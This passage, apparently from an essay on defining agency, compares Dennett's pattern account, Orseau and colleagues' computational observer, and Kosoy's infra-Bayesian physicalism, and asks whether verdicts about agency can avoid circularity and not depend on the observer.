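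Dennett's account of patterns avoids this result, because a short description can exist before anyone discovers it. Orseau and colleagues' account also avoids it, because their observer is a calculation that a computer can carry out without being an agent. Both approaches still need a language for measuring the length of descriptions, or a set of initial probabilities. The verdict is relative to that choice, but the definition isn't circular, because these are mathematical objects rather than agents. Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance be useful is harder to state without circularity, since usefulness seems to require someone with a purpose.

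Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, infra-Bayesian physicalism, instead takes one agent as given and starts from its hypotheses about the universe. Each hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, without mentioning that agent or assuming that the universe contains any. Other agents, like rocks, have to be found in that description. The theory defines which programs a universe is running and identifies other agents as the programs that score highly on a measure of goal-directed intelligence.

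The definition of a running program refers to the first agent's beliefs, so the theory always depends on that agent. Kosoy thinks different agents in the same universe could probably agree about which programs are running. If so, their verdicts about one another would be objective in the sense that they wouldn't depend on which agent made them. But the theory still wouldn't define agency by physical organisation alone, because it assumes an agent before it describes any physics.
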